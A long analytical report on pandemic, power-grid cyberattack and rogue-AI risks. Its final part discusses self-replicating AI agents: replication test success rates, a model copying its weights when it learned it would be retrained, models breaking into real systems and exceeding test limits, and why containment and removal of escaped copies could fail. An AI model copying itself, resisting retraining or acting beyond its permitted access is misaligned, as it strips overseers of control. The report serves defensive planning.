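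For the fast pathogen, even the higher price is only about $110 per vital worker. That excludes storage and replacement, and respirator filters last only two to five years. These are small sums for a national government, but Patel and colleagues found no evidence that the United States had enough of the right respirators or air cleaners when they wrote.

The calculations assume that people and institutions behave almost perfectly. Officials act at once, no vital worker stays away out of fear or to look after a relative, and everyone else stays at home. Patel and colleagues say that in reality fear would probably keep many workers away. Respirators might persuade some to come in, but the study did not estimate how many.

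Early detection also has limits. Patel and colleagues want the monitoring system to find a silent pathogen before 1% of the population has caught it. In the United States that would still mean up to 3.4 million infected people, all of whom would eventually die unless researchers found a treatment. The system would report an unfamiliar genetic sequence without showing how dangerous it was, which would make early restrictions even harder to justify.

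The saturating pathogen is much harder to defend against. Someone who worked outdoors for four hours a day would need equipment that cut the particles they inhaled by a factor of about 44 million. No mask that filters outside air is likely to do this. A sealed suit with its own air supply might, but Patel and colleagues had no figures for how well such suits work in practice. They also don't know whether large shelters would leak, or whether two filters in a row protect as well as engineers assume. Tests at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that each extra filter helps less than the last. Patel and colleagues think people could make most food and water safe by cooking, boiling or filtering it. But cooking would not replace crops and livestock that had died, so people who sheltered safely for a year might still be unable to produce enough food when they came out.

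### What officials said they would need

RAND also examined how a government might respond to a pandemic that AI had helped to cause. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, called Viral Uplift, with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

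The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their most important need. Patel and colleagues' silent scenario shows why, since stockpiled respirators don't help until someone knows to hand them out. The participants also wanted more intelligence work and better ways to track the spread of such weapons.

The views of participants in the exercises on how to respond depended on questions they had not settled beforehand. For instance, they had to judge whether AI had merely worsened existing biological threats or had changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and decide what would justify escalating against another country. The exercises recorded what participants thought they would need, so they are weaker evidence of how well the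 government would perform. But they suggest that officials would spend part of the first weeks debating matters they could have settled in advance. At the rate Patel and colleagues assume for uncontrolled spread, a one-week delay would multiply infections by about twenty.

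## How long a cyberattack could keep power and other essential services down

The death toll from a cyberattack on the power grid depends mainly on how long engineers take to restore electricity. Most people can manage without it for a few hours, but after a few weeks a city could run out of clean water and fuel.

### Four levels of damage

It helps to sort the damage by what people have to do to repair it. The times below are rough, and a single attack could do damage at every level.

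| Damage | What repair involves | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted service | Reconnecting equipment that still works | Hours to days |
| Destroyed data | Wiping computers and reinstalling their software from clean copies | Days to weeks for essential functions, months for the rest |
| Broken equipment | Repairing machines or installing new ones | Weeks if spares fit, months to years if factories have to build them |
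| Loss of the tools and people needed for repair | Reopening factories and training workers before other repairs can go ahead | Years or longer |

If an attack only switches equipment off, engineers can switch it back on once they think it is safe. Recovery takes longer if the attack destroys data. The US National Academies, in *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), explain that engineers must find, isolate, and then clean or replace every infected device. The work goes much faster if the power company has kept a trusted copy of its software, but even a missing licence can delay it. Some programs also need the internet to run again, and the internet may be down.

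After a hurricane, power companies lend one another repair crews. This would be harder after a cyberattack, because control systems differ so much between companies that an outside expert may need a long time to learn one.

Losing the means of repair does the most harm in the long run, because it slows all other repairs. For instance, the few people who know a control system well may be unable to get to work, especially during a pandemic. A blackout could become permanent only if this loss was worldwide and lasted until the survivors no longer had the skills to rebuild.

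### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, and they usually take it from the grid. If only one area has lost power, engineers can restore it from the edges, using electricity from next door. The National Academies say there is almost always a working area nearby. If there isn't, engineers have to perform a black start:

1. Operators find out which power stations and lines still work.
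2. They start a few specially equipped power stations that need no outside electricity, such as some hydroelectric dams.
3. They send the first power to nuclear plants, which need it to shut down safely. Next come other power stations, and the pumps that keep gas flowing to the ones that burn gas.
4. As more stations start, operators connect customers a few at a time, beginning with hospitals and other essential users. Supply has to match demand closely throughout, and connecting too many customers at once could shut everything down again.
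5. They build up several separate working areas, bring them into step with one another and join them together.
6. They reconnect everyone else as supply allows.

Power companies cannot fully rehearse restarting the grid, because they would have to black out their own customers. Their plans may depend on a particular line that turns out not to work. They also have to repair the control and communication systems while using them to restart the grid.

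Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday on 28 April 2025 because of a runaway rise in voltage, not an attack. Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco and from its own hydroelectric plants. Portugal borders only Spain, so its engineers began with a dam and a gas-fired station that could start without outside power. Portugal's transmission grid was working again soon after midnight, and Spain's by about four in the morning. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the blackout cost the country €1.6 billion.

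This is encouraging, since tens of millions of people had power again within a day. But the engineers had undamaged equipment and instruments they could trust. After a cyberattack, engineers might first have to check whether their readings were real.

### What attacks have done so far

Known attacks have caused short blackouts and very expensive losses of data. Two accidental blackouts are included for comparison.

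| Event | Who lost service | How long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to about 6 hours | No standard estimate |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv | About 1 hour | No standard estimate |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies and public bodies in many countries | Days to weeks | More than $10 billion |
| Northeastern United States and Canada, August 2003 (accident) | 50 million people | Up to 4 days | $4 billion to $10 billion |
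| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 (accident) | Most of both countries | Up to about 16 hours | €1.6 billion in Spain |

In the 2015 attack, Ukrainian staff drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. The control centres took much longer to repair and were still not fully working two months later. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* cites a finding that this return to manual control prevented much of the harm, but warns that American operators would find it difficult because their grid is more complex and some newer equipment may have no manual controls.

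NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine, spread around the world and made computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered one essential set of records from a single copy in Ghana, which survived only because a power cut had happened to disconnect the computer. Maersk also depended on businesses that the attack had not affected, such as the ones that sold it new computers.

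Companies sometimes shut down a service because they don't know how far an attack has spread. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for about five days after criminals attacked its business computers, even though the pipeline itself was undamaged. After a large attack on a power grid, similar caution could account for much of the delay in restoring power.

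### Replacing large transformers

Power stations use transformers to raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel a long way with little loss, and substations use them to lower the voltage again. The largest transformers are expensive and hard to move, and manufacturers often design them for a particular site, so a spare from elsewhere may not fit. The National Academies quote an earlier warning that they could take "months or years to replace".

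Delivery has become slower since then. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Much of that wait is time in a queue, so in an emergency governments could ask manufacturers to serve the stricken country first. Other customers might also give up transformers that were nearly finished. The delay would then depend on how many more transformers were needed and how fast factories could build them.

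Suppose an attack destroys *D* transformers, the country has *S* spares that fit, factories can supply *M* new ones a month, and the first arrives after *L* months. If there are too few spares, the number of months until the last replacement arrives is:

*L* + (*D* − *S*) / *M*

With 100 destroyed, 20 spares, ten new ones a month and a six-month wait for the first, the delay is 6 + 80/10, or 14 months. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the delay grows, and don't describe any real grid.

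| Destroyed | Spares that fit | New ones per month | Months until the last replacement arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Any number | 0 (installation only) |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 26 |
| 300 | 20 | 10 | 34 |

Most people would get power back before the last transformer was replaced. If engineers in the 14-month case could restore most service with 50 working replacements, they would need 30 new transformers besides the spares, and would have them after nine months. They might restore some service much earlier by rerouting and rationing power.

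Smaller temporary transformers would help too. In 2013 a US government project moved three from St. Louis to Houston and installed them in less than a week. The National Academies recommended stockpiling such transformers, with rules to keep power companies from using the stockpile for routine breakdowns and cutting back on their own spares.

A cyberattack that destroyed a hundred large transformers would go far beyond any attack in the earlier table, none of which destroyed even one. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and foreign factories could keep supplying replacements if they still had power. An attack that also blacked out the manufacturing countries could cut *M* to zero until they restored their own grids.

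### Estimates of the worst case

The most detailed public estimate is *Business Blackout* (2015), produced by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, with the University of Cambridge. It describes three variants of an attack that damages generators in the northeastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people. Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but technologically possible.

| Variant | Generators damaged | Average time without power | Time until 90% of the region has power | Cost to the US economy over five years |
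|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 3.8 days | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 8.1 days | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 13.8 days | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

In the standard variant, about half of the region has power again within three days. The rest waits longer, mainly because the power companies don't know why their generators broke and would rather lose sales than risk destroying working generators by reconnecting them. After service returns, engineers need another year to finish the repairs and find all the infected equipment.

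In the Lloyd's scenario, mobile phone networks fail within hours as their batteries and fuel run out. Water pumps and fuel stations stop, and shops can take only cash, which few cash machines can supply. Old and infirm people die in the summer heat, and some hospitals' backup generators fail. A chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill. Most people in the region would survive the weeks of disruption, and two-thirds of the country's economy lies outside the region.

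The Cambridge researchers also looked at US records of power outages from 2002 to 2014 (Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2*, 2015). The longest outage followed a wildfire and lasted 23 days, but it affected only 108,000 customers. Hurricane Ike cut off more than two million for up to 19 days. Extrapolating from such events, the researchers estimated that a one-in-200 outage would last 37 days.

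That figure comes from imperfect records, which include a thunderstorm that supposedly left 153 million customers without power in a region with fewer than 93 million residents. The durations seem more believable than the customer numbers, but they come mostly from storms and accidents. Most of the longest outages were also local, and a 37-day outage in one part of the United States would be very different from a nationwide outage of the same length.

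Knake, who relies partly on the Lloyd's scenario, expects an attack to cut off power for days in most places and up to several weeks in others. He thinks people could prevent the worst effects. Official reviews have focused more on preparation than on how long an outage would last. The US Department of Energy judged in its *Assessment of Electricity Disruption Incident Response Capabilities* (2018) that the country was well prepared for most power cuts but had gaps in its ability to handle a major cyberattack, including a shortage of electricity workers with cybersecurity skills. The National Academies likewise doubted that most power companies had enough staff with hands-on experience repairing control systems on a large scale.

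Stamber, Arguello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Intentional Threats* that researchers have studied how far an outage might spread much more than how long it might last. They add that the best models of restarting a grid assume that operators know the state of the whole network and can control it, and an attack could take away that knowledge and control. Estimates of a few weeks therefore rest on very little evidence about deliberate attacks.

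### The Plum Island exercise

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tested whether engineers could restart a grid while it was still under attack. In November 2018, more than 100 people took part in an exercise on Plum Island, New York, where DARPA had set up a small separate grid. In the scenario, the region had already been without power for a month. A team from power companies had to restart two utilities and supply power to a building that the government considered essential.

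Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* describes a test in which researchers spent a whole day chasing an apparent attack that turned out to be a harmless quirk of the grid. Rain grounded a balloon they had planned to use to find out where power was flowing. By the sixth day both utilities were supplying the building, but the attackers then knocked one of them out. The engineers restored power by the end of the seventh day.

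This success is weak evidence about how long a real repair would take, because the grid was tiny and the organisers adjusted the attacks so that the engineers would only just reach their goal. The exercise is more useful for showing what slowed the engineers down. They often needed help from the cybersecurity researchers, who were based on Long Island and had to wait an hour or two for a ferry. In a national blackout, power companies might wait days for an expert because so many others needed one. DARPA wanted to make the researchers' tools simple enough for National Guard troops to use with only a manual.

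### Whether a month without power would kill most people

Some campaigners for a stronger grid expect a much worse outcome. Chill and Swearingen, in *Grid Vulnerability Assessment*, define a "Black Sky Event" as a power outage of at least 30 days across all or nearly all of the United States. They think it would "kill vast swaths of the population". Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on threats to the grid, told Congress in 2015 that a year-long national blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans.

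These claims assume, among other things, that the whole country loses power and that almost none of it returns for a month. But the mainland United States has three largely separate grids, and a failure in one does not easily spread to the others. Even in the most extreme variant of the Lloyd's scenario, 90% of the region has power again after four weeks.

Chill and Swearingen also assume, as part of their definition of the event, that the services that rely on electricity stop working. This assumption matters a great deal because people would die mainly from the loss of water, food and medical care. But hospitals and waterworks often have backup generators, and a government could send them whatever fuel was available. It is unclear how long it could keep doing so if refineries and pipelines had no power either.

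Puerto Rico offers some evidence of how long a large blackout can last. In September 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid, and most of its 3.3 million people still had no power a month later. Engineers took about 11 months to reconnect nearly everyone. A study for the island's government estimated that there were 2,975 extra deaths in the first six months, not all of them caused by the loss of power. That was about 0.09% of the population. The same rate in the United States would mean about 300,000 extra deaths.

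Puerto Rico could get fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, which still had power. Nobody could send comparable help to 340 million Americans at once, so a national blackout would probably have a higher death rate. If it was ten times Puerto Rico's, about three million people would die and 99% of the population would survive. This estimate is crude, because deaths might rise sharply once food ran out. A year without power, food deliveries or outside help could perhaps kill most people, but nobody has shown how a cyberattack could cause an outage that long and complete.

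Chill and Swearingen also point out that attackers could strike again after engineers had made repairs. Russia has done this to Ukraine with bombs. From October 2022 it repeatedly hit power stations and substations, causing long rolling blackouts. But engineers kept much of the grid running through the following winters with the help of equipment from abroad.

The worst realistic outcome of a cyberattack is probably an outage that lasts months over a large part of one or more countries and kills a great many people, but leaves other countries able to help.

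### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Most of these estimates were made when a large attack required a rare combination of skill and patience. In Power Magazine's *Cyber Attack on U.S. Grid Could Destroy Dozens of Plants, Cost Billions*, Andrew Coburn of the Cambridge centre behind the Lloyd's scenario cautioned against panic, saying that getting past existing defences on a large scale would take an enormous amount of time and skill. AI could greatly reduce the time and skill attackers need.

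Until recently, AI seemed to make only a modest difference to cyberattacks. In July 2025, fifty experts met in Washington and broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Criminals were making plenty of money from older methods and had little reason to change.

Officials were more worried by autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on 3 November and warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expected AI to help attackers exploit old weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale. Experts had not yet seen attacks rise to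 match the number of weaknesses people were finding.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

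The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The FBI uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to use that term for AI. It said that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It described break-ins in which attackers stole data, and mentioned no power cuts. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that officials had blamed technical faults for most of the widespread US computer outages in the preceding weeks.

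These warnings are good evidence that attacks have become more common, but weak evidence of how long the worst outage would last. Stealing data from a power company is much easier than keeping its customers' electricity off. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also says it thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, and most criminals want money.

AI could lengthen an outage mainly by letting attackers strike many companies at once. Each company might be able to repair its systems in a week with enough help, but they would all be competing for the same few experts. AI could also help defenders find and fix infected software, which would relieve some of this shortage. Neither use of AI would much affect how fast a factory can build a large transformer.

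A more serious problem would arise if attackers could forge digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that a computer checks to confirm that a software update comes from its publisher and that nobody has altered it. If the code could be forged, a computer could not distinguish a repair from another attack. People could still visit the machines and install trusted software by hand, but they might have to do this at thousands of sites and replace any device that could not accept a new way of checking signatures.

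AI models have recently found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that digital signatures depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they have reported to the US government pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Power companies could use the time this gives them to find out which of their devices can switch to stronger signatures remotely and which need a visit from an engineer.

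## Whether AI agents that copy themselves could be stopped and removed

An escape of self-replicating AI agents might at first look much less serious than a blackout, which does its harm while the power is off and clearly ends when the power comes back. The copies could do less damage in their first months than an ordinary gang of online criminals, but people might still be unable to get rid of them. The important question is whether people could remove every copy, or at least keep the number from growing.

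*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that sorts losses of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). Its three categories cover incidents that are mild and brief, severe and brief, or severe and lasting. None covers mild harm that nobody can end, which a population of weak agents could cause for a long time.

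### METR's threat model

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which describes how AI agents could spread without human control. The agents first get loose, perhaps because somebody steals or publishes a model. They then obtain money and computing power, use these to run more copies of themselves, and become resilient enough to survive attempts to shut them down. A large enough population could eventually cause large-scale damage.

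METR doubted that the authorities could shut down a population of competent agents. Its staff disagreed about whether such a population would ever get very large. METR gave this threat a lower priority than some others because it expected AI systems of similar ability to be dangerous in other ways.

AI companies have also given replication lower priority. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scaling policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. In 2024 the company made replication a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the relevant thresholds. Models became much better at replicating over the same period.

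### What tests have shown since

To copy itself to a new computer, an agent has to get into that computer, transfer its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the software that runs them, and get the copy working. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model direct access to the new computer, and it copied itself in 70% of attempts. Air and colleagues also required their models to break in. They set up servers with deliberately weak security, told each model which one to attack, and counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions. The success rates below exclude attempts in which the model refused.

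| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These models run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of a model from the Chinese Qwen family instead. Anyone can download the Qwen models, and several of them copied themselves. The best succeeded in 33% of attempts while running on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

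Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They started the same Qwen model once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

The test left out some of the hardest steps. The servers had none of the defences that companies normally use. Each server also needed a processor powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. The agents did not have to find suitable servers with weak enough security, a step that Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

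An agent also has to try to copy itself. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has not seen models spontaneously try to replicate in its tests, even though their success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried in more contrived circumstances. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. But a person could tell an agent to spread, as Air and colleagues did, and might be unable to recall the copies.

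Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies relevant to loss of control and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they found on it conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which excludes the models that did best in the table above. The later results are strong evidence that agents can copy themselves onto poorly defended machines, but they show little about how far agents would get against ordinary security.

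### What agents have done on real systems

Several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during testing in 2026, though nobody intended them to. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were working on practice hacking exercises that had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

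The first search missed a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it happened in January and that the company did not identify it until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no others as severe, which suggests that such break-ins are rare. But Anthropic took seven months to notice a break-in by its own model even though it had a complete record of what the model had done, and nobody would have such records for agents that had escaped.

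That same summer, the AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access code, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department it might have information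 about a homicide. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects, and self-copying is not among the four kinds of behaviour it lists.

These incidents show that models sometimes gain access that nobody meant them to have. They are weaker evidence that agents would try to survive on their own, because the models broke in during hacking exercises they had been assigned. The models were also still running under their developer's control. Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), which it could do because it ran the tests. If agents had copied themselves onto other people's computers, defenders would have no single connection to cut and would have to disable every copy.

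### The arithmetic of incomplete removal

Suppose 10,000 copies are running and defenders remove 99.9% of them in one coordinated operation. Ten copies survive. If their number doubles every week, the time until the population is back to its old size is:

*d* × log₂(1/*s*)

Here *d* is the doubling time and *s* is the share that survived. If the agents double every week and one in a thousand survives (*s* = 0.001), they return to their original number in about ten weeks.

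| Share removed | Copies left | Weeks until there are 10,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 13.3 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

An operation that left a tenth as many copies would gain defenders only another 3.3 weeks, unless it removed every copy. Recovery time doesn't depend on the original population's size, so ten million copies would also recover from a 99.9% loss in about ten weeks if they had enough computers to run on. METR's staff disagreed about how large a population could become, but even a small one could be very hard to eliminate.

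The weekly doubling is an assumption, and the real rate could be much faster or slower. In Air and colleagues' experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. A population that doubled every hour would recover in ten hours, but organisations typically take about ten days to detect an intruder. If the population doubled once a month, defenders would have ten months to act before it recovered.

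Growth would slow or stop if the copies ran out of suitable computers. At the rental prices above, running 10,000 copies of a small model would cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million a week. Agents that could not earn or steal that much would have to use other people's machines without permission, and the owners might notice. Security updates could also fix the weaknesses the agents had been using. Ten copies might die out by chance, but if each independently had an even chance of leaving no descendants, the probability that all ten would fail is about 1 in 1,000.

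The most important assumption is that defenders stop after one operation, when they would probably keep looking. The next table starts with the ten survivors and assumes that their number doubles each week and defenders then remove some of them.

| Share removed every week | Copies after ten weeks |
|---|---|
| None | About 10,000 |
| 25% | About 580 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 60% | About 1 |
| 75% | Probably none |

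Removing slightly more than half of the copies each week would therefore be enough to gradually shrink the population. This is much more hopeful than the results in the first table. Security teams could succeed through steady work where a single operation failed, without having to find every copy at once.

But the copies that survived the first operation would be the ones that were hardest to find, so defenders who caught 99.9% the first time might catch far fewer than half of the remainder. Escaped agents could also blend in with legitimate AI work across the internet. Defenders would not know how many copies existed, so they could not tell whether they had removed 99.9% of them or 60%.

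The arithmetic leaves out two further problems. Dormant copies use no processor time, so defenders could easily miss them. And if anyone can download the escaped model, removing every running agent would still leave it available. Some of the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments fetched the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring their own, and anyone could do the same to start a new population.

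### Removing the agents before restoring services

Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and his emergency planning mostly covers the first kind. He also distinguishes accidents from hostile AI. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to follow, much as trading programs can crash a stock market. An automatic cut-off can stop the interaction and then reset quickly. A hostile system would adapt to people's responses, so he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

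He sorts the responses into three classes. Escaped agents that resisted removal would count as hostile, and for them the classes look like this:

| Class | Response to a hostile AI | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems (at most a single data centre), and using other AI systems against it | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters and parts of the internet, disabling robots, and coordinating with other countries | Serious disruption, including to supply chains |
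| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production | Catastrophic, possibly for billions of people |

Gruetzemacher thinks authorities should move up a class only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. He also expects the jump from class 0 to class 1 to be large. An AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably be in many places, and shutting down two or three buildings would achieve little.

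Class 1 measures would work only if the agents needed computers that the authorities could reach, such as those in large data centres, which have owners and addresses. Agents running on home computers and small rented servers in dozens of countries would be much harder to cut off, and no government could do it alone.

Gruetzemacher puts a stage he calls threat neutralization between containment and the lifting of restrictions, because contained copies could start up again once restrictions ended. Every week spent searching for copies would add to the damage, and engineers might then need days or longer to restart the services. Leaders would be under great pressure to declare success early, and hidden copies would probably avoid drawing attention, so there would be no obvious sign that the leaders were wrong.

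He suggests two ways around this, both expensive. People could leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring electricity but keeping the networks disconnected. Or they could replace the network and computing equipment, which would make them almost certain that no copies remained. He doubts that anyone would replace the equipment unless the damage was already close to existential.

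Preparation would cost less. His examples include power stations that people can always shut down by hand, whatever their software does, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. These measures would give defenders more time by making it harder for the copies to gain control over anything physical, but they wouldn't remove any copies from the internet.

### Three last resorts

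In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures the United States might be able to take, alone and at short notice, against an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that could wreck electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and the only way to find out would be to try it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and large data centres may be among the better protected. Power lines are more exposed. The attack might therefore do less harm to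 the AI than to the people fighting it, who would lose electricity and communications they needed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all these operators at the same moment, and many are outside the United States.
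- **Names.** Computers use a directory to turn website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this directory, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical approach. Most lookups would fail after about a day. A capable AI could keep using the numerical addresses.
- **Physical connections.** More than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, including planned ones, link the world's networks. Disconnecting the busiest would slow traffic a great deal, but Vermeer thinks complete disconnection is physically impossible in the time available.

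An internet shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run other infrastructure. At best it would contain the AI. People would still have to remove the copies, without the internet to coordinate the work.

The third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", could spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Others could hunt for copies and delete them. This option would probably do the least collateral damage of the three. The defending systems might also have an important advantage, because people could give them entire data centres while the rogue AI had to find computers wherever it could. But no such tools exist yet, and a system independent enough to win might also be beyond human control, while restrictions that kept it safe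 could make it lose.

Vermeer thinks the specialised AI, though highly speculative, is more likely to work than the other two, and that even all three together might not be enough. He concludes that governments should plan with other countries in advance and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. Some preparation has begun, and RAND has rehearsed the US response to a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

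His findings are discouraging if an AI is both very capable and already everywhere. They are less relevant to weaker agents, which might not know how to keep communicating after the directory failed and would leave defenders time to use the local measures he set aside.

### Weak agents everywhere, or one capable system

Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AI by how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in the systems people depend on.

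| | Not yet entrenched | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that defenders can contain easily | A swarm of replicating agents, each unsophisticated but very hard to eradicate as a group |
| **Highly capable** | A system that has just escaped and still depends on computers people can identify | A system that controls money or physical assets and has prepared for attempts to stop it |

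People have already contained something like the swarm without managing to remove it. In 2009 an alliance of technology companies and internet authorities acted against Conficker, a self-copying program that had infected millions of Windows computers, by blocking its makers from sending it instructions. Years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines but did relatively little harm. A swarm of AI agents would need much more continuous attention because, unlike Conficker, it could develop new ways to spread. But if defenders kept its numbers down, people could live with it as a permanent problem, as they do with spam and computer fraud.

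With a highly capable system, the first hours or days might decide the outcome. Cutting power to a few buildings could be enough while the system still depended on them, but would achieve very little once it had backups elsewhere and some control over the infrastructure that people would use against it. The people in charge would have to decide whether to act with very little information, when acting on a false alarm and waiting for proof would both be harmful.

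Others argue that a single release could be impossible to undo. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classifies the release of autonomous AI models as "Almost Impossible" to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a cluster with only a few can run it. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a government deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it might have no way to prove this to its rivals. Barnett thinks governments should prevent anyone from training such models, because controlling them afterwards would be far harder.

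That argument is convincing about the copies, but people might recover anyway, because a model that nobody can delete may still be too weak to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Escaped agents that didn't improve would also fall behind, since defenders would have better AI systems every few months. A formidable agent might become easy to catch within a year.

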